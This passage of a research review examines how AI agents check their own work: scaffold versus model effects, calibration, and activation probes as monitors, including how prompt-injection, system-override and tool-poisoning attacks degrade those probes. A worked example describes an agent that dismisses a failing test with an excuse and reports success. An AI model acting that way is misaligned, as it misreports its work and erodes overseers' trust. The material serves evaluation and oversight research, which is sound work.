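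When the researchers replaced the local copy of Wikipedia with live web search, the agents trained on the new reward stayed better calibrated than those trained for accuracy alone and were about as accurate. Discrimination carried over less reliably. The 3B model's AUROC was higher than after accuracy-only training (0.823 vs. 0.659), but Qwen3-4B's was lower (0.765 vs. 0.825). With a Python interpreter in place of search, the reward cut the 3B model's calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, the error fell only from 0.692 to 0.573, and the AUROC was still close to chance at 0.548.

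It is less clear whether the agents learned to judge what their searches had found. The reward depends only on the outcome, so an agent can also earn it by recognising the kinds of question it tends to get wrong. A researcher could distinguish the two by keeping a question fixed, changing the search results, and checking whether the agent's confidence changes with them.

### Doing without the tool

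A verifier call might be the easiest check to move into the weights, because it is already a model's judgement. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that uses web search to answer questions about images. During training, GPT-5 saw the correct answer and marked which search results were useful. The agent marked them too, and the researchers rewarded it more when its marks agreed with GPT-5's, then removed GPT-5.

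The agent scored 64.2% and 64.1% on two test sets. A version without this training, which consulted GPT-5 while answering, scored 60.6% and 58.3%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards training, because GPT-5 had the answers only during training. Even so, a small model took over a job that the scaffold had given to a much larger one. The trained agent still searched for about 60% of the questions, so training had moved the judging of evidence into the weights, but the agent still relied on search to supply evidence.

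Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Tool-to-Self* whether a model's weights can absorb what a tool does. They trained a model that reads images and can call on tools to read text, parse charts and locate objects, and measured its accuracy with and without the tools at intervals. The tools' benefit peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and later fell to 3.6. The overall score kept rising as the benefit shrank, so the model's accuracy without tools must have been catching up.

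Ordinary learning could explain some of that. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that models trained to crop and zoom improved mainly in what they could do without the tool, and that training mostly made the tool less harmful. To isolate what came from the tools, Cui and colleagues trained a second model on the same data without tools. Among questions that a tool's output had originally turned from wrong to right, they counted those that the tool-trained model now solved unaided and the second model did not.

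The result depended on whether the model's input contained the information needed to answer. These models process a reduced version of an image, which may blur small print beyond recovery. The researchers therefore ran each tool on the reduced version. If its output still led to the right answer, the tool had only computed something from information already in the model's input. On questions of that kind, the tool-trained model's extra successes peaked at about 19% and then fell to 14%. On questions where the tool had needed the full image, they stayed at about 2%, which the researchers treat as noise. Many of those questions became learnable too when the model was given sharper images, so its input had lacked the necessary information.

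Cui and colleagues then trained for this result directly. They withdrew the tools gradually and had the model write what each tool would have returned, rewarding it for matching the real output. This raised the share from 14% to 42%. Switching the tools off abruptly halfway through gave 27%, and penalizing the model for each tool call gave 13%. These results all concern reading images, where a tool supplies evidence for an answer. They don't show whether a model can absorb a tool that tests an answer.

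An experiment with code gave a much less encouraging result. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models 32 examples and the terms found so far in a hidden logical rule, then asked them to find the next term among 220 possibilities. With 31 terms already known, two small Qwen models could usually find the next one by writing and running a program.

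After a model succeeded, the researchers stopped letting it run code and asked it for the next term. The working program and its output stayed in the conversation, and the model could revise its answer three times. Over 500 trials, the smaller model's accuracy went from 0.2% to 0% and the larger one's stayed at 0.4%. Random guessing would give about 0.45%.

Koplow and colleagues put the program in the prompt and did no training, so their result doesn't contradict the one from images. It does show that a model can have a correct procedure in its prompt and still fail to carry it out. By a rough count, each answer required about 500 small logical calculations, and errors in a few of them could make the answer wrong. Larger models can go further before they fail. With 15 terms known and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 out of 10 puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6. With 127 terms known, each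 solved 3 out of 100. When they could run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 50 out of 50 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.

A check is therefore a good candidate for the weights if it is a fairly short calculation on information the model already has. The hotel's model could learn to trace a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2028 through any booking function it reads. Tracing thousands of bookings this way is also calculation, but it is too long to trust. Reasoning alone cannot establish whether the payment service still accepts a certain date format. Training could include that fact, but the weights would not reflect a later change.

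Even a short simulated check can miss errors that a real one would catch. If the model wrongly believes that a date library ignores leap years, it will make the same mistake when it writes the code and when it imagines running it. The output of a real run would reveal the mistake.

### Does practice with tools weaken unaided checking?

There is little direct evidence on this. The closest results concern solving problems rather than checking work, and they show that training on tool use can greatly reduce a model's accuracy without tools. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate runs in which a stronger model used Python. Its accuracy without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It ran out of space before finishing in 44% of these attempts,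 which the original model never did. It kept writing programs, inventing their output and reasoning from it.

The loss was avoidable. Mixing in runs that used no tools brought the unaided score back to 49.0%, and the complete training method, which added reinforcement learning, raised it to 58.5%. The first programs that Jin and colleagues' model wrote were also no worse than those of a model trained without tools.

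None of these experiments measured how many errors a model catches without tools. A researcher could measure this by showing the model the same faulty patches before and after it trains with tools, with no tools either time. The invented outputs are a reason to expect some harm, since a model that imagines a passing test may stop looking for the fault. Cui and colleagues also taught their model to invent tool outputs, and its accuracy rose. But they scored each invented output against the real one during training, and Cheng and colleagues' model, trained only on tool runs, had no such correction.

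## What can a test of the bare model show about the deployed agent?

Questioning a model directly costs much less than running it inside a finished product, so developers often test the bare model and assume the result holds for the agent. That assumption is safer if scaffolds change the model's behaviour only a little, but researchers who have measured the change disagree about its size.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that among frontier models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts at each. The minimal scaffold had no checks and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed old messages and retried failed calls. The full one also made the agent check itself at every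 step and could return the work to an earlier state.

| Repairs solved | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The scores vary much more along the rows than down the columns. Averaging the variance of the three rows gives the scaffold variance, averaging the variance of the three columns gives the model variance, and the first is 7.8 times the second:

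$$\frac{(29.56+12.17+13.72)/3}{(1.72+1.17+4.22)/3}=\frac{18.48}{2.37}\approx 7.8$$

The ranking of the models also changed between scaffolds. Comparing three pairs of models across three pairs of scaffolds gives nine comparisons, and in six of them the model that did better in one scaffold did worse in the other. However, three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one extra success in 200 attempts, so they could easily disappear in a rerun.

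In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that replacing its usual scaffolds with Claude Code or Codex had almost no effect on an agent's time horizon. The time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results, while Triframe makes extra model calls before each step to propose several actions and rate them. Sceptics had suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better because Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned them to their own models.

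METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its earlier ones from ReAct and Triframe. It repeatedly drew random samples from the results to see how much of the difference could be chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

### Why the measurements disagree

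A ratio like 7.8 depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from minimal to full, a combination that will nearly always produce a large ratio. If we add an invented fourth model that solves 30%, 35% and 40% of the repairs, the scaffold variance hardly changes, but the model variance rises from 2.4 to about 102, and the ratio falls from 7.8 to less than 0.2. The paper restricts its argument to comparable models and does not present 7.8 as a universal figure.

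METR's choices had the opposite effect, because it compared scaffolds that already worked well. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe. All the agents had tools, so the result can't show how a bare model compares with an agent. A difference that is not statistically significant may also still be real.

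When Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on medical tasks, the model accounted on average for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and chance differences between runs for 18%. In the software repairs above, a similar calculation attributes about 88% of the variation to the scaffold and 3% to the model, though it can't separate out chance.

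In the medical study, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance also depended on which models were included, even with the same tasks and scaffolds. On questions about long patient histories, the ratio was 0.64 for all five models and 1.45 for the three in the paper's main table.

The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. In *When Agents Fail*, the model MiniMax M3 scored from 12.7 to 87.0 across four scaffolds on LOCA-Bench, which requires planning over long contexts. On VitaBench, a set of multi-turn service requests, its scores with the same four scaffolds ranged only from 45.1 to 51.0.

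*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks, reports that moving the model HY4 from one scaffold to another raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model within a fixed scaffold changed the score by 5 to 6 points. The 11-point gain comes from one model in two scaffolds. About 2 of those points came from planning chemical syntheses, where HY4 scored zero in the weaker scaffold because that scaffold could not coordinate the specialised tools.

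These results are compatible, since each describes a particular set of models, scaffolds and tasks. None gives a general figure for converting a bare-model score into an agent's score.

### A task score is not a measure of self-monitoring

All five comparisons measured task success, but agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how well they notice mistakes. An agent that gets 60% of its tasks right at first and never notices an error has the same final success rate as one that gets 40% right at first and then finds and fixes a third of its failures.

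A score can leave out whether an agent noticed a problem with its work. In a transcript from METR's test, Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway, so its score would have been the same if it had noticed nothing.

Scaffolds can also raise scores without helping the agent catch mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds on two tasks, clinical calculations and patient histories, for each of the five models, making ten comparisons. In eight of them, scores on the questions that every scaffold answered differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions answered differed by up to 54 percentage points. Much of the apparent improvement came from the agent finishing and submitting an answer.

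Whether an agent finishes a run is a poor guide to whether its work is right. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several days, Kimi K2.7 finished every run properly in Codex but scored 12 out of 100, while in OpenCode it finished 88% of its runs properly and scored 70. In *DeltaScience*, 68.4% of the runs that scored zero had finished and delivered work that failed the evaluator's check. That figure doesn't show whether the agents doubted their answers.

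Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and assign recovery from errors to the scaffold. They write that the response to a problem "does not improve when the model is upgraded". The ten-agent study by Luo and colleagues is evidence against this. All ten models ran in the same scaffold, but their repair rates for errors that their checks exposed ranged from 24% to 76%.

### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

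*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared models questioned directly with the same models in scaffolds, which METR did not do. It scored 60,112 answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, to questions from four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks measure social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

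Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a few simple tools. In the second, a critic running the same model reviewed the first answer, and the model could then revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered those in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call that included the original question.

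The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when questioned directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, and both effects fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

Much of that last drop seems to come from a change in the question. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the smaller questions almost never saw the options. Gringras tested this explanation by giving those calls the options, on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions with five of the models. Across the five models, direct questioning produced 854 safe answers, map-reduce produced 681, and map-reduce with the options produced 784. Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The share varied from 91% for Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The added text also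 told the model to consider the options, so that instruction may have helped as well.

Even without a scaffold, the format of a test can change a model's score. When models answered the same questions in their own words instead of choosing an option, they scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because another model graded the free answers while a program scored the multiple-choice ones.

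#### Why the average hides large effects

Map-reduce seemed to have almost no effect on sycophancy on average, but it had a large effect in two of the models. Gringras left Gemini 3 Pro out of this comparison because a different version of Gemini had answered the questions.

| Answers that resisted the user's opinion | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
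| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average is small because the losses and gains cancel out. It is a fair estimate of map-reduce's effect on this group of models as a whole, but a company that deploys Opus 4.6 needs the results in the first row, because the average is a poor guide to the effect on any one model.

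Nobody knows why the two models moved in opposite directions. Gringras did not restore the options on this benchmark. A later look at the smaller questions found that Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in about half the cases and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Models agreed with the user more often when these details appeared, but that doesn't show that the details caused the agreement.

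The critic's average effect was small, but it sharply reduced accuracy on one type of question. Some passages in the bias benchmark say who did something, and others leave it open. With the critic, the models' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage left the answer open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained it.

In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the wording of the review. The most aggressive warning about bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and made them more likely to answer "unknown" when the passage gave the answer. The most aggressive warning about misconceptions raised accuracy on the misconceptions benchmark for all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. When a scaffold includes an instruction to look for one kind of error, the model can evidently raise false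 alarms about it, much as Vestrum's auditor replaced correct answers with a statement that they couldn't be confirmed.

These results are weaker evidence about agents that check their work with tools. ReAct gave the models only a calculator, a search of the question's own text and a scratchpad, and they used these tools in only about a quarter of the runs with complete records. In the rest, the model answered in a single call, which is close to a bare-model test with a longer prompt. It isn't surprising that the scores stayed within two points. The benchmarks also did not measure whether a model had noticed its own mistake.

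### Two ways a bare-model test can mislead

Suppose a tester shows the bare model some faulty work, and it flags a share $b$ of the errors by reading. In the agent, tools expose a share $t$ of the errors that reading would miss. They can also hide errors. A passing test may reassure the agent so much that it lets through a share $s$ of the errors that it would have caught by reading. The agent's detection rate is then

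$$D = b(1-s) + (1-b)t$$

and it differs from the bare model's rate by

$$D-b = (1-b)t - bs$$

The bare-model test measures only $b$. Suppose $b$ is 40%. In a scaffold that makes the hotel's agent try many dates, $t$ might be 50% and $s$ might be 10%, so the agent catches 36% + 30% = 66% of the errors. In a scaffold that accepts any passing test, $t$ might be 5% and $s$ might be 25%, so the agent catches 30% + 3% = 33%. The bare model's score of 40% is therefore 26 percentage points too low for the first agent and 7 points too high for the second.

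These figures are invented, but agents have shown both effects. A critic's test exposed a fault in MiniMax M2.5's date pattern that the model's own tests had missed. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, false tool results often replaced answers that models had got right unaided. Those cases are lost right answers rather than missed errors, but they show how easily a tool's output can override a model's own correct answer.

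The other problem concerns confidence. An agent's overconfidence is its average stated confidence minus its success rate. If tools raise average confidence from $c_0$ to $c_1$ and the success rate from $a_0$ to $a_1$, overconfidence changes by

$$(c_1-c_0)-(a_1-a_0)$$

Tools create overconfidence when they raise confidence more than they raise success. For example, a bare model might state 60% confidence on average and be right 55% of the time. With weak self-tests, it might state 90% and be right 65% of the time. Its overconfidence would grow from 5 percentage points to 25, but someone who tested only the bare model would call it nearly calibrated.

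Tools can also reduce overconfidence, as search seems to have done for the small Qwen model that Xuan and colleagues tested on Natural Questions. A tester can't assume whether tools will raise or lower overconfidence and has to measure the effect with the tools running.

Pasting a tool's output into an ordinary question is not a good substitute, because the models Yang and colleagues tested almost never adopted false code outputs presented that way.

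### What the bare model's result can still establish

If a bare model finds the February fault by reading the booking function, the ability to find it must be in the model's weights, and a scaffold could use that ability by asking for a careful review. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. Codex, for example, wrote poor alarms for AppWorld until someone added one paragraph to its instructions.

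A tester can also use the bare model to compare two versions of the weights. Giving both versions the same faulty patches and the same prompt shows whether training changed how well the model finds faults in its work by reading it. If the company's scaffold stays the same, a sharp drop in that ability is a good reason to test the whole agent again.

Some bare-model tests isolate one step of a check. A tester can ask the model to choose dates for the booking function, work out the expected number of nights, or interpret a log from a failed run. The engineering study that had models write tests without running them isolated the writing step, and it showed that the model best at programming was not the best at testing.

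The bare model's detection rate should carry over to the agent when the agent has no tool that bears on the question. In the formula, $t$ and $s$ are then both close to zero, so $D$ is close to $b$. For example, the hotel's agent might have to judge whether its reply to the guest answers the complaint. Running code won't help with that, so a test of the model's reading is informative if the prompt and the material resemble what the agent will see.

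### A test of the whole agent

A better evaluation would start by testing each model with each scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend using at least two of each and keeping the task order, software environment, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules the same across all tests. For self-monitoring, the scaffolds should differ in how they handle checking, and one should be the scaffold the company ships. The evaluators should publish a result for each pairing, because averages can hide changes as large as those in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

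Researchers would then need to switch off the checking tools. Wang and colleagues built a scaffold called MH-Lab that let them remove one mechanism at a time. Without summaries of old messages, a Qwen model ran out of space in its context window in 67 of 72 runs on browser tasks. Its success rate fell by 39 percentage points because its runs broke down. If removing a checking tool made runs break down in a similar way, the result could look like a loss of self-monitoring.

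Removing a test runner is also awkward because many agents edit and test through the same command line. The replay method that Luo and colleagues used suggests a way around this. The agent works normally until it has a complete solution. The evaluators save that point, determine with hidden tests whether the solution is right, and restart several copies of the agent from it under different conditions:

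| Condition after the first complete solution | What it shows |
|---|---|
| All tools work | How many errors the agent normally catches |
| Code execution and search are off | How many it catches by rereading |
| The test runner skips a test but reports a pass | Whether false reassurance hides errors or raises confidence |
| The test runner reports a false failure | Whether the agent questions the tool or damages correct work |
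| The bare model reads the same solution | How well the cheap test predicts the other results |

Every copy is given the same solution, so differences in how hard the errors are to find can't explain differences between conditions. Comparing models would still need care, because a stronger model usually leaves subtler errors.

The false results should contain a clue, such as a log that lists 11 completed tests when the project has 12. If nothing distinguishes a false pass from a real one, the agent can reasonably trust it, and the experiment would measure only how well the evaluators can deceive the agent. Some runs should start from correct solutions so that the evaluators can count false alarms.

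For each pairing and condition, the results should include:

- the success rate and the share of runs that gave an answer
- the share of wrong solutions that the agent flagged and the share it repaired
- the share of correct solutions that it flagged by mistake
- its stated confidence compared with its success rate, and its AUROC

Researchers should ask the agent for its confidence at the same points and with the same wording in every condition, because the wording can change its estimate.

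Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose measuring the share of detected problems from which an agent recovers within a given number of steps. This would be useful for studying repairs, but it leaves out every error that nobody noticed, because it counts only detected problems such as tool errors and rejected patches. They also propose publishing each score with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold, including its checks and stopping rules. A buyer could then at least see whether the tested agent resembles the one for sale.

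The full design would require many tasks. Distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 360 wrong solutions per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, if each condition uses different solutions. If half of the first solutions are wrong, that means more than 700 tasks per condition. Reusing the saved solutions in every condition reduces the number. A company with one product could begin with its own model and scaffold and add the crossed comparison later.

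### The European Union's rule on scaffolds and tools

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already addresses part of this problem. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security.

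The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes it hard to argue that only the bare model needs testing. It says that one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". In risk assessments, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those in wide use.

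The glossary defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range that is likely attainable. It also requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. Suggested ways to get sound results include repeating evaluations in different environments and inspecting trajectories in detail.

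According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires developers who sign the Code to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that make it unlikely that a test underestimates the model or that the model deceives the testers. Those methods must match what people who might misuse the model could do and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. The institute's examples include adapting the scaffold and the tools.

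A change of scaffold can also require a new assessment. Signatories must repeat the full process if the way the model is built into AI systems changes substantially, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the same overview.

The evidence above supports testing a model in its expected context, but elicitation is meant to find out how much the model can do, not to measure its self-monitoring. This encourages developers to use a strong scaffold, whereas an agent's failure to notice its own mistakes may appear only in a weak one, such as a customer's product with no test runner. The developer may never see that product, and the Code requires a description of how the model fits into AI systems only as far as the developer knows. None of these provisions calls for a detection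 rate or a measure of calibration, so a developer could follow them all without learning how often its agents miss their own errors.

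## What can overseers learn by examining only the model?

The developer, the customer or an outside evaluator has to judge an agent's work once it is in use. This overseer may have up to three sources of evidence: the bare model's answers to questions, the model's activations recorded while it works as an agent, and the log of the agent's tool calls and their results.

Suppose the hotel's agent tests whether a stay from 28 February to 1 March 2028 counts as two nights. The scaffold runs the test, which fails because the booking function returns one. The model receives the result, writes that the failure comes from an old calendar file and is unrelated to the repair, and reports success. The scaffold then runs the hotel's own test suite, which also fails, but sends that result only to a supervisor's screen, not to the model.

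If the overseer asks the bare model whether the patch is right, the answer reveals nothing about this run, because the question doesn't mention the test. The activations and the log reveal more:

| Moment in the run | Activations | Log |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the test command | Perhaps a sign that the command is wrong | The command |
| The test fails | Nothing until the model reads the result | The failure |
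| The model dismisses the failure | Perhaps whether it registered the error | The excuse it gave |
| The hotel's suite fails | Nothing | The failure, if the log includes the scaffold's own checks |

The gaps in the activations column follow from how a model works. It computes its activations from its weights, written $\theta$ here, and the text it has read or written so far. At token $t$,

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

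Two copies of the hotel's project might differ only in a calendar library that the model never opens, with the leap-year test passing in one copy and failing in the other. Until the result arrives, the model has the same text in both runs, so its activations are the same except for rounding differences, and no probe could tell the runs apart. If the model has read the table that lists February as having 28 days, its activations may contain a good prediction that the test will fail, but that prediction could still be wrong, whereas running the test shows whether it fails.

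The suite's result never enters the model's text, so it leaves no trace in the activations. When the game-playing programs that Cao and colleagues studied broke down, no model was running, so there were no activations to read.

Anyone who has the weights and the complete text of a run can recompute the activations later, so the activations add no information beyond the weights and text. But they may reveal something the text doesn't state. For example, when agents in *FeatureArc* dismissed failing self-tests, the logs couldn't show whether the models had registered a real error. A probe might help with that, although the experiments below tested a different use.

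### Probes that look for faulty tool calls

The When2Tool probes predicted which tasks a model would fail without a tool. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used probes to detect errors in the tool calls themselves. Each of 18 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, received 750 requests. A program compared each call with the correct one and sorted the errors into six types: unreadable calls, arguments of the wrong data type, invented names, missing arguments, unnecessary calls, and plausible but wrong values. Ordinary software can catch some of these but would struggle with the last two.

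The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each call, at every fifth layer. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They excluded models that made correct calls 80% of the time or less.

The signal was strongest in the middle to late layers. Most models had an AUROC above 0.80 across most layers, and the 70-billion-parameter models averaged about 0.06 higher than those with around 8 billion. A simpler measure, how low a probability the model assigned to its own call, had an average AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

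Probes also detected kinds of error that were absent from their training. Yeats and colleagues trained them on errors such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others such as wrong data types and invented names. They also swapped the two groups. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models in both directions, and 0.05 to 0.1 higher for large models. This suggests that the probes had learned something fairly general about incorrect calls. As with When2Tool, though, a probe might do well partly by recognising requests that any model would find hard.

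These scores would still produce many false alarms. For most models, the share of flagged calls that were wrong, averaged over possible alarm settings, was more than 3.5 times the overall error rate. If one call in ten is wrong, a ratio of 3.5 means that 35% of flagged calls are wrong and about two alarms in three are false. The estimates for individual models are also rough, because a model with more than 80% accuracy makes fewer than 150 errors in 750 calls, which leaves fewer than 45 for testing its probes. The requests were short and clearly specified, unlike much of an agent's work.

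A correct call can also run a useless test. A probe of this kind might flag a command in which the hotel's agent types the wrong date, but there is no faulty call to detect when the agent correctly runs a January test that can't expose the February fault.

### What happens to a probe under attack

An overseer would probably train a probe on ordinary runs and then rely on it when something unusual happens. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested this with three models on simulated workspace, banking, travel and Slack tasks. They trained probes only on benign runs, then tested them on different tasks, both without an attack and under three kinds of attack. Prompt injection hides malicious instructions in data the agent reads, system override targets the agent's instructions, and tool poisoning targets its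 tools.

The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities when it generated each token of the call.

| Model and measure | Benign | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 9B, probe | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| GLM 9B, entropy | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.711 | 0.733 |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.575 | 0.642 |
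| Qwen 7B, entropy | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.782 | 0.799 |
| Qwen 14B, probe | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.431 | 0.731 |
| Qwen 14B, entropy | 0.736 | 0.763 | 0.758 | 0.759 |

Under the system override attack, the probe on the larger Qwen model did worse than chance, tending to rate right actions as riskier than wrong ones. Entropy remained about as useful as before. The other attacks did little harm to the probes, and Bhandari and Lingthep don't know why system override made this one unreliable.

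After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found significant differences between the probe and the simpler measures only for that model under that attack. The comparison also favours entropy, because the researchers calculated it from the finished call, while their probe read the model's state just before the call began. They probed only the last layer, which Yeats and colleagues found may not be the best one. These choices could explain why the probe was weaker even in benign runs, but not its fall from 0.695 to 0.431, since it read the same layer at the same point throughout.

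A probe that reads the model before it acts can score steps where the model should have called a tool but didn't, which entropy can't do because there is no tool call to measure. The model made this error in 311 of the 4,147 scored steps. An agent that skips a necessary test makes the same kind of error.

An overseer who can read a bad decision in the activations may still be unable to correct it there. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, trained classifiers to detect when a model was about to choose wrongly between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. They then altered the activations to push the model towards the right choice. With the small model Phi-3.5, this produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. But the classifier also flagged 93 decisions that were already right, and altering the activations made 52 of them wrong,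 so the method must have corrected about 107 errors.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining a model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email. It may ask the recipient to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The harm comes from the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could prevent the misuse only by making the model refuse to write ordinary emails as well. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners.

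They limit the argument mainly to misuse and expect it to apply less strongly to accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any context. They don't consider work on the model useless.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its use, and objected to blanket statements that rule out either. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether someone can establish safety by examining the model, while O'Keefe asks where to intervene. A developer may have good reason to train a model to test leap years, even though nobody can tell from the weights whether a customer's agent runs any tests.

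The argument about missing context holds for only some self-monitoring errors. A model that reads a false pass from a faulty test runner is like the model that writes the phishing email, because better weights can't supply information missing from the text it is given. But the faulty February table is in the code that the model reads. Whether the model notices the fault when asked to look depends largely on its weights, and a developer can test and improve that ability in the model itself. O'Keefe's case-by-case approach therefore seems the better guide here, provided that the overseer knows which step of the check failed.

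### Who answers for a missing check?

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like to treat safety as a model property partly because it would make accountability simple, since a company would be liable if its model's safety guarantees failed and not otherwise. A later framework published by the Knight First Amendment Institute describes many of their criticisms as compelling. It is meant to structure the debate rather than settle it, and it raises the question of whether current practice places responsibilities on the right actors.

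Suppose one company supplies the hotel agent's weights and another supplies its scaffold. The scaffold company releases an update that no longer requires a leap-year test, and the agent starts to miss the February fault. The bare model's scores don't change, and a probe would give the same reading for the same text. Only the log changes, because the test no longer appears in it. The scaffold company made the change and holds the log, so it should be responsible for the lost check.

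If the weights company releases a model that is worse at reading code, the responsibility moves to that company, which can find the decline by comparing the old and new weights. The scaffold company may not learn of it until errors reach its customers.

The two changes can also combine. The scaffold company might drop its required test because the current model always writes one. The weights company might then release a model that rarely does. Chen and colleagues found enough variation in how often models in the same scaffold write tests to make this possible. Either change alone would have left a test in place. Comparing the agent before and after each update can't show how much each change contributed to the loss, for the same reason that it couldn't separate the effect of the better model from the effect of the tests.

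Narayanan and Kapoor mention one way to decide such cases, the principle of the least-cost avoider, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. They raise it for companies that host models and could watch for misuse. Here the duty would fall mostly on the scaffold company, which can run its own faulty patches through the agent before it adopts new weights. But only the supplier of the weights can reliably tell the scaffold company that they have changed. A contract could require the supplier to give notice and the scaffold company to test again after either update.

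### What outside evaluators can see

An outside evaluator can learn about the agent only from what the companies provide. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify this access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

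| Level | Access to the model | Information about the agent and its runs |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its answers and written reasoning | System prompt and a description of its permissions, tools and scaffolds |
| AL2 | Token probabilities and fine-tuning | Tool configurations and sampling settings |
| AL3 | Full activations | Design of the scaffold and full transcripts of the company's internal evaluations |

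At the lowest access level, evaluators can question the bare model and learn that the agent has a test runner, but they may not learn when the scaffold uses it. They can put the model in their own scaffold and keep complete logs, but those logs come from a different agent. They need AL3 access to read activations or study the company's scaffold. Token probabilities, which Bhandari and Lingthep found at least as useful as their probe, are available at AL2.

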